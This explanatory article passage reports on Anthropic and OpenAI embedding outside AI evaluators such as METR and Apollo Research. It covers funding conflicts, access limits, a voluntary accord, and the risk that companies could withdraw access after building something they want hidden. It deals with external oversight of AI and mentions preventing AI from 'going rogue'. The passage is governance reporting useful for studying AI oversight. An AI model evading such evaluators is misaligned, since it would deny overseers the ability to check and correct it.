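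Some of the evaluators are more independent than others. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and with the consulting firm Accenture, whose work it funds directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Accenture and Anthropic already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators wrote in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Nonprofits avoid that conflict more easily, but they still need funding. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the field needs "a viable business model".

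OpenAI took longer and has promised less. On 16 November it signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, for a first phase of embedded assessments. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements don't give them the employee-level access Altman promised. He hopes the first phase will lead to full access. OpenAI said it was meeting its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement from September in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but it didn't mention Altman's stronger promise.

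Both companies let the evaluators in voluntarily and could presumably end or narrow the arrangement later. They would have the strongest reason to do so after building something they didn't want outsiders to know about. If METR lost its access, it could at least warn the public by disclosing the loss.
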